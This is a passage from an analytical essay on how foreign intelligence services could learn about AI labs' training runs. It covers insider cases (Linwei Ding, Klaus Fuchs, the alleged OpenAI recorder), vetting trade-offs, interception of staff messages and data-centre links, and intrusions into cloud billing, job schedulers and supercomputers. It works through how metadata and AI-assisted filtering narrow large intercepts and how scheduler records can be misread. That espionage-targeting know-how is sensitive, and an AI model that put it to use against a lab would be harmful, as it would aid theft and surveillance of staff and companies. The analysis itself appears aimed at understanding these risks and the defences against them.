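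Google logged its employees' file transfers, so its records held evidence of the theft for more than a year and a half before anyone had a reason to check them. A thief who avoided investor conferences might have gone undetected for longer.

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than two thousand pages of trade secret material and describes the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

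On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left his seven theft convictions in place. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge concluded only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

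On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha.

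Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the August ruling. Perhaps Ding copied the files methodically but his plan for using them was disorganized. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The case is therefore good evidence of how much one insider can take, but not of what the Chinese state has learned from insiders.

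### What Ding's files could reveal about a run

The categories in the indictment cover designs and specifications, which describe how Google's clusters worked but not what they were doing on a given day. None of the categories is a list of jobs, a reservation calendar, a training log or an inventory of checkpoints, so none directly answers any of the five questions in the first section.

The files could still have helped someone who had other sources. Someone estimating the size of a job could use the TPU documents to find the chip's peak speed and make a better guess at utilisation, but would have to get the number of chips and the duration elsewhere. Design documents for the allocation software might also explain how Google ranks its jobs and what the entries in its records mean, which would make a stolen job list easier to read.

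Such knowledge stays useful for as long as the lab keeps the same chips and software, which may be years, whereas a scheduler entry is out of date within days. This may be why an insider who wants to build a company steals designs. An intelligence service interested in a particular training run would instead want the records that Ding apparently did not take.

Ding himself might have revealed more than his files did, because he could have explained what his colleagues were working on. But his duties included making GPUs run efficiently, and Google has said that it trained its Gemini models on TPUs, so he may not have been close to the most important training runs. Nothing in the Justice Department's documents suggests that anyone asked him about a training run.

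### What Klaus Fuchs knew about dates and quantities

Historians have a much fuller record of Klaus Fuchs, an insider who did report on a secret project's schedule. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled the Nazis, joined Britain's atomic bomb project and began volunteering its secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Much of the evidence comes from what Fuchs and his courier, Harry Gold, told investigators in 1950. They were recalling meetings from five years earlier, but Soviet documents published since the 1990s support parts of their account.

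In June 1945 Fuchs met Gold in Santa Fe, gave him a description of the plutonium bomb and told him that a test was near. A Soviet intelligence memorandum from the following month gave the expected date as about 10 July, though Fuchs may not have been the only source for this, since Soviet intelligence had others at Los Alamos. The test took place on 16 July. An error of six days is about as good as anyone could expect, given that the Americans kept revising the date. A well-placed researcher at an AI lab could probably report the planned start of a training run about as accurately, but the run could be delayed in the same way.

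Fuchs also reported that the United States was making about 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and 20 kilograms of plutonium a month. The first plutonium bombs each contained about 6 kilograms, so the plutonium alone would have been enough for three bombs a month, or around forty a year. According to declassified American figures, the stockpile contained only nine weapons in the middle of 1946 and thirteen a year later. Even if Fuchs's rate was right when he gave it, it was a poor guide to the number of bombs. In March 1946 the operators shut down one of the three plutonium reactors to preserve it. Bombs also needed other parts, and many of the people who knew how to assemble them had gone home. Similarly, knowing how many chips a company receives each month doesn't tell an outsider how many it is using for one training run.

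Few people understood the physics of the bomb better than Fuchs, but he could not see what happened outside his own laboratory. He did not run the factories in Tennessee and Washington State, and he took no part in the decisions about using the bomb. Gold recalled that in June Fuchs doubted it would be ready before Japan was defeated. The Americans dropped it on Hiroshima two months later, and Fuchs admitted to Gold that he had underestimated American industry. An AI researcher who knows a new model's design in detail could similarly misjudge how soon the company will get the chips to train it.

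### CIA appeals and Chinese travel limits

The CIA has openly asked Chinese citizens to volunteer as sources. On 2 October 2024 it published advice in Mandarin, Korean and Farsi on how to contact it. On 1 May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos in which actors play a senior party member who fears the next purge and a junior official who resents working for his superiors' benefit. The CIA needed new sources partly because China had dismantled much of the agency's network there more than a decade earlier.

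Neither video is about AI, but an official who approves a data centre's electricity supply or reviews requests for state-funded computing might know which company is about to start a large project. The CIA hasn't said how many people responded. An agency official told Reuters in 2025 that the CIA would not be making more videos if they weren't working, but outsiders can't check this.

China has meanwhile tried to limit foreign access to its AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported around 1 March 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might disclose confidential information about the country's AI progress, or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the Chinese authorities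 afterwards. Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

Limits like these make careless talk at a conference less likely and defection harder, but they do little to stop an insider who can communicate from home. They also cut researchers off from colleagues abroad, who are a source of ideas as well as a security risk. Google took a more limited precaution while Ding worked there, automatically restricting employees' network access when they travelled to China, Iran or North Korea.

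### What defences cost a laboratory

Vetting checks people's backgrounds before they get access, but people can change after they are hired. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that employers tend to verify people's identities and then trust whatever they do afterwards. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Ding case supports it. Fuchs passed several British security reviews even though the security service had information about his communist past.

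Vetting also produces false alarms, and these would greatly outnumber the spies because spies are rare. The share of suspects who are really spies is:

spies flagged ÷ (spies flagged + innocent staff flagged)

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, five of whom work for a foreign service. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of spies, which is probably generous, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag four or five spies and about 250 innocent people, so fewer than one suspect in fifty would be guilty. The lab would have to investigate all of them or take 250 good engineers off their projects. Government-style clearances would also often take many months, and they are generally closed to non-citizens.

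Compartmentalisation limits what each employee can reveal, on the assumption that some may be disloyal. It works best against people who need only a small part of the information to do their jobs. Google restricted the trade secrets that Ding took to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding was one of those employees, so the restriction did not stop him. An infrastructure engineer who keeps a frontier training run going would qualify for access to its details in the same way.

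This defence can slow research. The physicist Richard Feynman ran a group at Los Alamos that did calculations on punched-card machines, and its young technicians had not been told what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman recalled that once security officers let him explain the project, the group began inventing better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. He told this story from memory many years later, and other improvements probably contributed. Still, secrecy can slow an AI lab in a similar way, because a researcher who doesn't know that another team has tried an idea may spend weeks of computer time trying it again.

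A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the US government. If so, some measures that protect a lab from foreign spies may also keep its own government from hearing about poor security or a dangerous model.

Warning the staff costs much less. According to the Journal, OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners, and to beware of seduction. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. These warnings should help with people who might talk unwittingly, but someone who has already decided to steal may only learn from them what the security team looks for. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said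 there was no perfect solution short of constantly watching employees on camera or checking them whenever they leave the building.

### The dispute over foreign-born staff

The hardest question about vetting is whether laboratories should treat Chinese nationals as a special risk. Several Trump administration officials have called their employment at AI and technology companies a national security vulnerability and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing.

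Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee in April that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and that the vast majority were probably Chinese nationals. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argued that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, leaves these researchers little choice if Beijing makes demands. Harris and Harris add that the Chinese Communist Party uses family and financial ties to pressure people, including US citizens. They consider all American frontier labs "almost certainly" penetrated.

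These arguments show that Beijing can pressure some researchers, especially those with relatives in China, but not how often it has done so or how many have complied. The 38% figure comes from a 2022 survey of where researchers studied, so it doesn't measure citizenship or loyalty. Harris and Harris rely largely on anonymous interviews and a few public cases, one of which is an attempt to trick OpenAI employees with deceptive emails, which requires no insider.

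Both also overstate what the record shows about Ding. Mahmood testified that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts, but the Justice Department announcement of the verdict that he cited describes no such encounter. He testified four months before Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Harris and Harris wrote that a former Google engineer had "siphoned" trade secrets to Chinese firms, but the charges that reached the jury concerned copying and possession, and the defence denied that he had transferred anything.

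US prosecutors have also acted on mistaken suspicions. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go to trial. After a jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding that he had been caught in confusing rules about his work in China and had not tried to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, and the Biden administration ended the initiative the following month. Chhabria raised a related concern about the Ding case in April 2025. While indicating that he would probably let the espionage charges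 proceed, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, as Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports.

Nationality is also a crude test. Suppose the imaginary lab above employs 1,500 Chinese nationals and, though this is very unlikely, all five of its spies are among them. Banning them would remove 299 innocent people for every spy. It would also miss anyone working for another country or from another background. Abouammo, who spied for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen. Fuchs was foreign-born, but Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who independently gave the Soviet Union information about the same bomb, was from New York.

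The evidence on lost talent is suggestive but comes mainly from universities. A 2023 paper by Xie and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many people who think about leaving never do, and scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But if Chinese researchers are more than a third of the top group, losing even a modest share would hurt American laboratories.

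Such suspicion could also give China some of the information it was supposed to protect. In 1950 the United States stripped Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, of his security clearance over alleged communist sympathies. He went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. An AI researcher who went home after feeling unwelcome at an American lab would take recent knowledge of its plans and methods, and Chinese intelligence would not have to recruit anyone to get it.

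## What could intercepted communications reveal?

A foreign intelligence service with no recruits inside a lab may still be able to learn what the staff tell one another. Staff who think they are talking only to colleagues have little reason to mislead a listener. But they also have no reason to explain anything, and much of what they say will depend on what everyone in the conversation already knows.

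### What people say about a run

Workplace messages probably contain the most detail. Engineers use them for urgent questions, such as whether a run can restart tonight, so news of a delay often appears there before anyone updates the official schedule.

Executives at a meeting give fewer details but explain more of their reasoning. They argue about which project gets the chips, whether to rent a second site, and how long a release can wait. For example, OpenAI had publicly promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power, but Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Someone who overheard such a refusal would have learned which work the company valued more. But executives also tend to round their numbers and may refer to a training run only as "the spring run".

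Calendars list future events. For example, a launch review on 3 March with the heads of research, infrastructure and finance suggests that a training run will start soon afterwards. If someone postpones the review by two weeks, the run is probably late.

Phone calls often involve outsiders, such as a cloud provider or an electricity company. These calls can help locate a site because an electrician has to know which town a building is in, even if colleagues just call it "the new hall".

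### Content and metadata

An eavesdropper may get the content of a message or only its metadata (who sent it to whom, when, and how large it was). For example, suppose that on the evening of Thursday 5 March, three employees exchange four messages about Heron, the invented job from the previous section, which needs 40,000 chips for ten weeks. The analyst already knows each person's role, perhaps from a professional networking site.

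| Message | What the metadata suggests | What the content adds |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04, infrastructure engineer: power work in Hall B has slipped, so Heron can't start on Monday. The earliest date is now the 23rd. | An engineer is working late | Heron should have started on the 9th and will be at least two weeks late |
| 21:06, capacity planner: the video team can keep its 8,000 chips until the 20th, but then Heron needs them. | The matter is urgent and may concern the allocation of machines | Heron outranks the video project |
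| 21:31, research leader: Heron must have all 40,000 chips. If Hall B can't supply them, use the other site. | The matter also affects research | The lab has a second site that it might use |
| 21:34, infrastructure engineer: the other site has an older network, so the run would take a third longer. A large file is attached. | The engineer has sent a document, perhaps a plan or a log | At the second site, a ten-week run would take more than thirteen weeks |

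The metadata fits a delayed training run, but it would fit a customer outage about as well. The content gives a start date and a reason for the delay. Combined with the planned length, the start date suggests a finish around 1 June. The analyst still doesn't know where Hall B is, what kind of model Heron will produce or whether the run will start on the 23rd. The content includes nothing about checkpoints because the run hasn't started.

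Metadata is more useful in bulk. Several months of it would show who normally works with whom, so an analyst could notice a change. If the engineers on night duty usually send twenty messages a night and then send ninety a night for ten weeks, a large job may have started, though a difficult product launch could have the same effect.

The boundary between content and metadata is also less clear than the table suggests. If the three colleagues were writing in a channel named "heron-launch", most systems would treat the name as metadata, but it would reveal much of the first message's content.

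### Traffic between data centres

Intelligence services have collected both kinds of information from the links between a company's own buildings. On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's, at points outside the United States. The report relied on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One of them gave a total of about 181 million new records in thirty days, including e-mail metadata as well as text, audio and video. The NSA denied that it was using foreign collection to get around American legal limits.

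Google and Yahoo already encrypted many connections between their users and their servers. But much of the traffic between their data centres was unencrypted, because it travelled on private lines that the companies trusted. The programme collected users' communications and had nothing to do with AI training, but a modern laboratory may use similar lines to train one model at several sites or to send a checkpoint between sites. If that traffic were unencrypted, anyone who copied it could get the checkpoint.

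Google had begun encrypting these links before the report and sped up the work. In March 2014 it announced that it now encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links at the end of that month. An eavesdropper on such a line can no longer read the content without the keys.

Encryption often leaves the volume and timing of traffic visible. Copying a checkpoint for a model the size of V4-Pro would fill a 100-gigabit line for about 25 minutes, by the estimate in an earlier section. Bursts of that size every few hours might mean that a laboratory was copying checkpoints to a second site, but a backup of customer data could look the same. Some equipment hides the volume and timing too, by encrypting the whole optical signal, including the unused capacity.

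This gives an eavesdropper a reason to target the places where people speak, type and read, rather than the connection between them. For example, a microphone in a meeting room picks up words before any software can encrypt them.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer installed a hidden audio recording device at the company in September 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), published on 13 October, announced a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the claims against him.

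According to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. They concluded it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room regularly covered sensitive research, business plans, dealings with governments and unpublished technical progress. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* also lists product plans and commercial partnerships among the topics discussed there.

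OpenAI then put a camera in the room. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports the FBI's claim that the camera filmed Alfozan, who had no authority to use the room, checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

The recorder found on 30 September was in place for two days, so it can't have recorded all the audio that investigators say they have. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article based on the Financial Times, says that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of audio on Alfozan's laptop and accused him of recording dozens of meetings in three weeks. If the figure is right, most of the audio came from earlier recordings or other equipment. Security staff also found a second,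 similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

He also allegedly asked a company productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Antena 3 identifies the tool as Codex, an OpenAI product, and reports that he repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly looked for internal context, such as Slack messages about the meeting. If prosecutors are right, he was using metadata to find content, since someone with a recorder can use a calendar to choose which room to record and when.

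Prosecutors say at least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports their claim that many of the recordings involved "what may be trade secrets", and that the employee uploaded some of them to Dropbox. These accounts don't mention a training run or a cluster. A technical update could include how a run was going, and a business discussion could include where to rent machines, but this is a guess based on what was usually discussed in the room.

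OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Daily Pakistan (2026). The statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, where someone could learn the start date of the next training run without accessing a company file.

The October reports did not establish a foreign sponsor. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, the complaint did not allege spying, but prosecutors wrote on 18 October that Alfozan might have wanted to advance his own business, aid a foreign government, or both. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyer replied that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. In November prosecutors added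 that he had been in touch with the Saudi communications minister. These contacts may have been innocent, since he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known among people who connect Silicon Valley with the kingdom.

Mint reported that the first of his lawyers to comment called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had charged him only under a recording law. His lawyers later described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

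Prosecutors have not expanded the charge since. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted him on 27 October for unlawfully intercepting oral communications. In November, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

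At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This does not contradict the earlier concession, because having such material is not enough to prove theft. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### The breach of OpenAI's forum

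The New York Times reported on 4 July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its AI technologies. The details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. According to the Times, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The Times' sources said the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has published no evidence for this, so outsiders can't judge whether it was right.

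Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its security.

The hacker could probably have learned which ideas OpenAI's researchers thought were promising, and perhaps what they wanted to train next. Engineers may also have discussed schedules or machines in the forum, but the report does not mention either, and nobody has said so publicly. A rival government that relied on the press would not have learned of the breach until more than a year later.

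### One flaw in Slack or the iPhone

Proponents of MAIM have argued that a single flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Both kinds of access have precedents. In July 2024 a hacker published more than a terabyte of data from Disney's Slack, including over 44 million messages by the Wall Street Journal's count. He got in through one employee's account, without needing a flaw in Slack, and took what that employee could see. A flaw in Slack's own servers might expose many companies at once.

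In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had found spyware on several dozen of its employees' iPhones. The spyware could record through the microphone and report the phone's location, and the oldest traces dated from 2019. Kaspersky specializes in detecting spyware, so an AI lab could easily have missed it too. However, the attackers had to combine four flaws that Apple had not known about.

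The claim about "most AI companies" is too broad. OpenAI uses Slack, but Google and ByteDance have their own messaging products. Many Chinese engineers also carry phones made by Huawei or Xiaomi. The claim therefore describes Chinese spying on American labs better than American spying on Chinese labs.

For the labs it does fit, such access would reveal a lot about plans, because researchers discuss which run matters and why, and planners discuss when it should start. Slack may also contain some technical information, because engineering teams often set monitoring software to post alerts there. An alert about a failed machine might include the machine's name, the job's name and the number of completed training steps.

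This would still be a poor guide to machines and locations. Alerts usually concern the machines that fail, so they don't identify every machine in a run. The names are internal labels, and matching them to a building would require a separate record. If software copies a checkpoint to a second site every night, staff may never mention it unless the copying fails.

Phone locations don't solve this either. Engineers can run a cluster from an office or home hundreds of kilometres away, so their phones would lead an analyst to the wrong place. The phones of the technicians who replace broken parts would lead to the right building, but these technicians often work for the data centre's owner and may not know whose model is on the machines.

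Intercepted communications could plausibly reveal what a lab intends to do. A government would probably also need access to the job scheduler or the cloud provider's records to learn where a training run was executing.

### Finding the relevant messages

Even good access produces far more material than anyone can use. In the documents about the Google and Yahoo programme, NSA analysts complained about old e-mails that Yahoo was moving in bulk between its data centres. These e-mails made up about a quarter of what the programme collected each day and had little intelligence value.

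An AI lab would present the same problem. If 5,000 employees each sent 100 messages a day for 90 days, they would produce 45 million messages, about as many as in the Disney leak. Suppose only 500 of those messages contained a useful fact about the training run. A filter that caught 90% of the useful messages and wrongly selected one in a thousand of the rest would pick out 450 useful messages and about 45,000 useless ones. An analyst would have to read about 100 of the selected messages to find each useful one.

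Metadata can narrow the search before anyone reads a message. Suppose an analyst uses it to identify the thirty people who organise large runs, and that they wrote 400 of the 500 useful messages. They would have sent 270,000 messages in all. The same filter would now select 360 useful messages and about 270 useless ones, so more than half of the selection would be worth reading. However, the analyst would miss the 100 useful messages that other people wrote.

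Chinese hackers who broke into American phone companies seem to have worked in a similar way. US officials said in December 2024 that the hackers had taken metadata about a large number of people but had probably targeted the content of calls and messages of fewer than a hundred.

AI has recently made sorting recordings and messages much cheaper. One person would need four working weeks to listen to the 160 hours of audio reported in the Alfozan case. Prosecutors say Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of his recordings, sorted them by date and renamed the files according to their contents. A language model could also read the whole archive in the example above for $2,250, assuming 50 tokens a message (2.25 billion tokens in total) and a price of $1 per million tokens.

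This makes it easier to find every message about Heron, but not to understand them. Of four start dates in the archive, one might come from a plan that managers had dropped, one from an engineer's guess, and two from schedules that changed within a week. The newest date may be the best guess, but if the team settled the date in person, all four may be wrong.

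## What could intrusions into cloud providers, job schedulers and lab networks reveal?

A job scheduler records when each job begins, so someone who could read it would know which of those four start dates for Heron was right. An outsider would need cyber espionage to read it. An intruder might also target the cloud provider's business systems, or the network where the lab's staff keep their plans and results.

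### The cloud provider's records

Cloud providers bill customers by usage, so they record how many machines each account used, for how long and in which region (an area that may contain several data centres). If the records showed that one account started using 40,000 chips on 23 March and had kept nearly all of them busy since, a single entry would give an intruder the customer, the capacity, the rough location and the start date.

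Records of chip use would not show what the chips were being used for. The pattern of use gives a hint, because people ask chatbots more questions by day than by night, while a pretraining run needs the same machines day and night. But reinforcement learning can also keep chips busy around the clock, and a company with users on every continent has no clear overnight drop in demand. If a lab runs experiments when customer traffic is low, the combined load may look like one steady pretraining run.

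Support requests are an exception, because customers can tell the provider what the machines are for, such as by complaining that a faulty switch has stopped "our main pretraining job".

The account name can also be misleading. In the Malaysian arrangement described earlier, Aolani owns the machines and ByteDance uses them, so the building owner's records might mention only Aolani. A lab that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, has no outside provider.

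A large cloud provider may serve several competing labs. An intruder with access to its billing system could compare the labs' chip use month by month, which no single lab's network would allow.

### Five jobs in a scheduler

On 1 April, the imaginary lab's scheduler might list the following five jobs, including Heron, the run that slipped to 23 March in the previous section.

| Job | Owner | Chips | Start | Time limit | Priority | State |
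|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron | Pretraining | 40,000 | 23 March | 70 days | High | Running |
| plover | Product | 30,000 | 2 January | None | Highest | Running |
| wren-7 | Pretraining | 12,000 | 16 March | 30 days | High | Running |
| finch | Reinforcement learning | 4,000 | 27 March | 14 days | Normal | Running |
| teal | Pretraining | 20,000 | 20 April (requested) | 60 days | Low | Waiting |

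It is safe to conclude that Heron has started, and its start date is more certain than anything in the staff's messages. The four running jobs occupy 86,000 chips, so the lab has at least that many, and Heron uses nearly half of those 86,000. If Heron runs for the full seventy days, it will use 2.8 million chip-days. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that is about 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro took.

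Other conclusions look just as safe but could be badly wrong. Suppose this is what the lab is really doing:

- Plover has the highest priority because it answers customers. It isn't training anything.
- Heron will probably not end on 1 June. Seventy days is the point at which the scheduler would stop the job, and engineers can extend the limit or finish early.
- Wren-7 is the seventh restart of a run that began on 5 January. The table makes it look sixteen days old, with 192,000 chip-days behind it. Over the full 86 days it has used about a million, nearly three times as many as Heron so far, and it is almost finished.
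- Finch is practising, on an early Wren checkpoint, the later training that will turn Wren into a product. It's the smallest job in the table and the best sign that a release is near.
- Teal may never run. A team asked for the chips to keep its place in the queue, and its managers will drop the project if a smaller test fails.

An analyst who ranked these jobs by size would be watching Heron while the lab prepared to release Wren.

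The table also doesn't show where the machines are. A fuller version would list the machines in each job, but only by internal label. If the lab's second site has its own scheduler, its jobs would be missing, and nothing in the table would reveal the gap. Checkpoints don't appear either, because they are kept in the storage system.

A series of tables would correct some of these errors. Someone with a table from every day since January would have seen each Wren job stop and the next one start soon afterwards on the same number of chips. Many schedulers also keep a history of finished jobs, which would show the same pattern. Neither source would show what Finch is for or whether managers still want Teal.

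### Plans and results on the lab's network

Explanations like these are more likely to be on the lab's own network, in research plans and experimental results. A planning document might list Wren as the next release and Heron as its successor.

Training logs record progress directly. Suppose Wren has completed 430,000 of 480,000 planned steps, at about 5,000 a day. It should then finish in ten days, around 11 April. Someone who had only the scheduler table, which lists a 16 March start and a thirty-day limit, might think the run was about half done.

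The network would also hold a lot of misleading material, because researchers propose runs that never get any chips and keep old drafts. An intruder might find three plans for Heron, each a different size, and possibly none that names the town. The intruder would need the scheduler's figure of 40,000 chips to tell which plan the lab adopted.

### What known intrusions exposed

No public case shows a state reading a rival AI lab's training schedule. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an intrusion becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. Harris and Harris report that, according to lab insiders, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If so, the thieves could probably have read schedules as well. But the insiders are anonymous, and the claim doesn't include a lab, model or date that anyone could check.

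In the best documented intrusion into a cloud provider, a hacking group called Storm-0558 got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, links the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US ambassador to China and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department ran the chip export controls. The hackers could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

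The State Department discovered the hackers before Microsoft did. It noticed unusual activity on 15 June, after an alarm built by its security team went off, and contacted Microsoft the next day. The alarm used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, so customers on cheaper plans couldn't have set one up. The board concluded that the hackers could have opened essentially any account in Microsoft's business email service, anywhere in the world, but they seem to have chosen people who dealt with China policy. The same access to an AI lab's email might have exposed its contracts and plans, but a separate system assigns jobs to machines.

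In a second intrusion at Microsoft, hackers from a different state reached the company's corporate email, source code and internal systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft blamed Russian intelligence and said that the hackers had been inside from late November 2023 until it detected them on 12 January 2024, and that they were at first looking for information about themselves. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power at the time, so some managers' email could have mentioned how many chips OpenAI would need and when. Nobody has said publicly that the hackers saw such information.

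Intruders have also reached machines that run a queue of large jobs. On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh shut users out of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer for academic research, and within a week centres in Germany and Switzerland had found intruders too. On shared research machines an ordinary user can often list everyone's jobs, so the intruders could probably have read the schedules. A European security team linked at least some of the attacks to cryptocurrency mining, which requires access to the chips but not the schedules. The centres' public statements don't make clear how long the intruders had been inside.

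The closest public case to reading the five-job table involves Ray, a program many companies use to spread AI jobs across a cluster. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over poorly protected Ray clusters for at least seven months. Ray has a control page that lists jobs and machines, so the attackers could have seen what each cluster was doing. Oligo said they stole passwords for other services and mined cryptocurrency. OpenAI has used Ray to train its models, but Oligo did not name the victims, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI was one of them.

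The most recent case is the intrusion into Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was the world's fastest until 2022. Intruders were in its operating network from 10 to 13 November 2026. According to Jiji Press' *利用者の個人情報流出か＝理研、スパコン「富岳」など*, a maintenance contractor noticed suspicious traffic on the 12th, and RIKEN, the research institute that runs the machine, confirmed the intrusion the following afternoon. RIKEN stopped Fugaku at 4.30 a.m. on the 14th. Haslam (2026), in *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, also reports that the intruders had installed unauthorised software.

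RIKEN then ended every running and waiting job and revoked the users' login keys, according to the Russian article *Суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали через публичную веб-страницу* (2026). From that morning, any job list the intruders had taken would no longer have shown what the machine was doing, though it could still have shown who had been using it and for how long.

The information about users will stay accurate for longer. 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026) summarises RIKEN's second report, published on 20 November. The intruders reached the names, addresses, phone numbers and affiliations of 4,222 people. They also collected 430 credentials for supercomputers and clouds elsewhere, and tried to use some of them. RIKEN is treating all of this as leaked. It has found no concrete sign that research results got out, though users' research files were among the data at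 risk.

A state interested in AI might find the affiliations more valuable than the files. If thirty employees of one company had accounts on the same machine, the company was probably doing substantial work there. The names and email addresses of up to 375 users of Rikyu, RIKEN's supercomputer for AI research, may also have leaked. The published accounts don't identify the intruders or the outside systems they tried to enter.

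On 6 February 2026, an account called FlamingChina began advertising data that it said came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, which serves more than 6,000 clients. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a CNN report by Yee, puts the alleged amount at more than 10 petabytes. A person claiming to be the hacker said the copying had taken about six months. If the claims are true, the centre apparently failed to notice the copying, and outsiders learned of it from the thief's advertisement.

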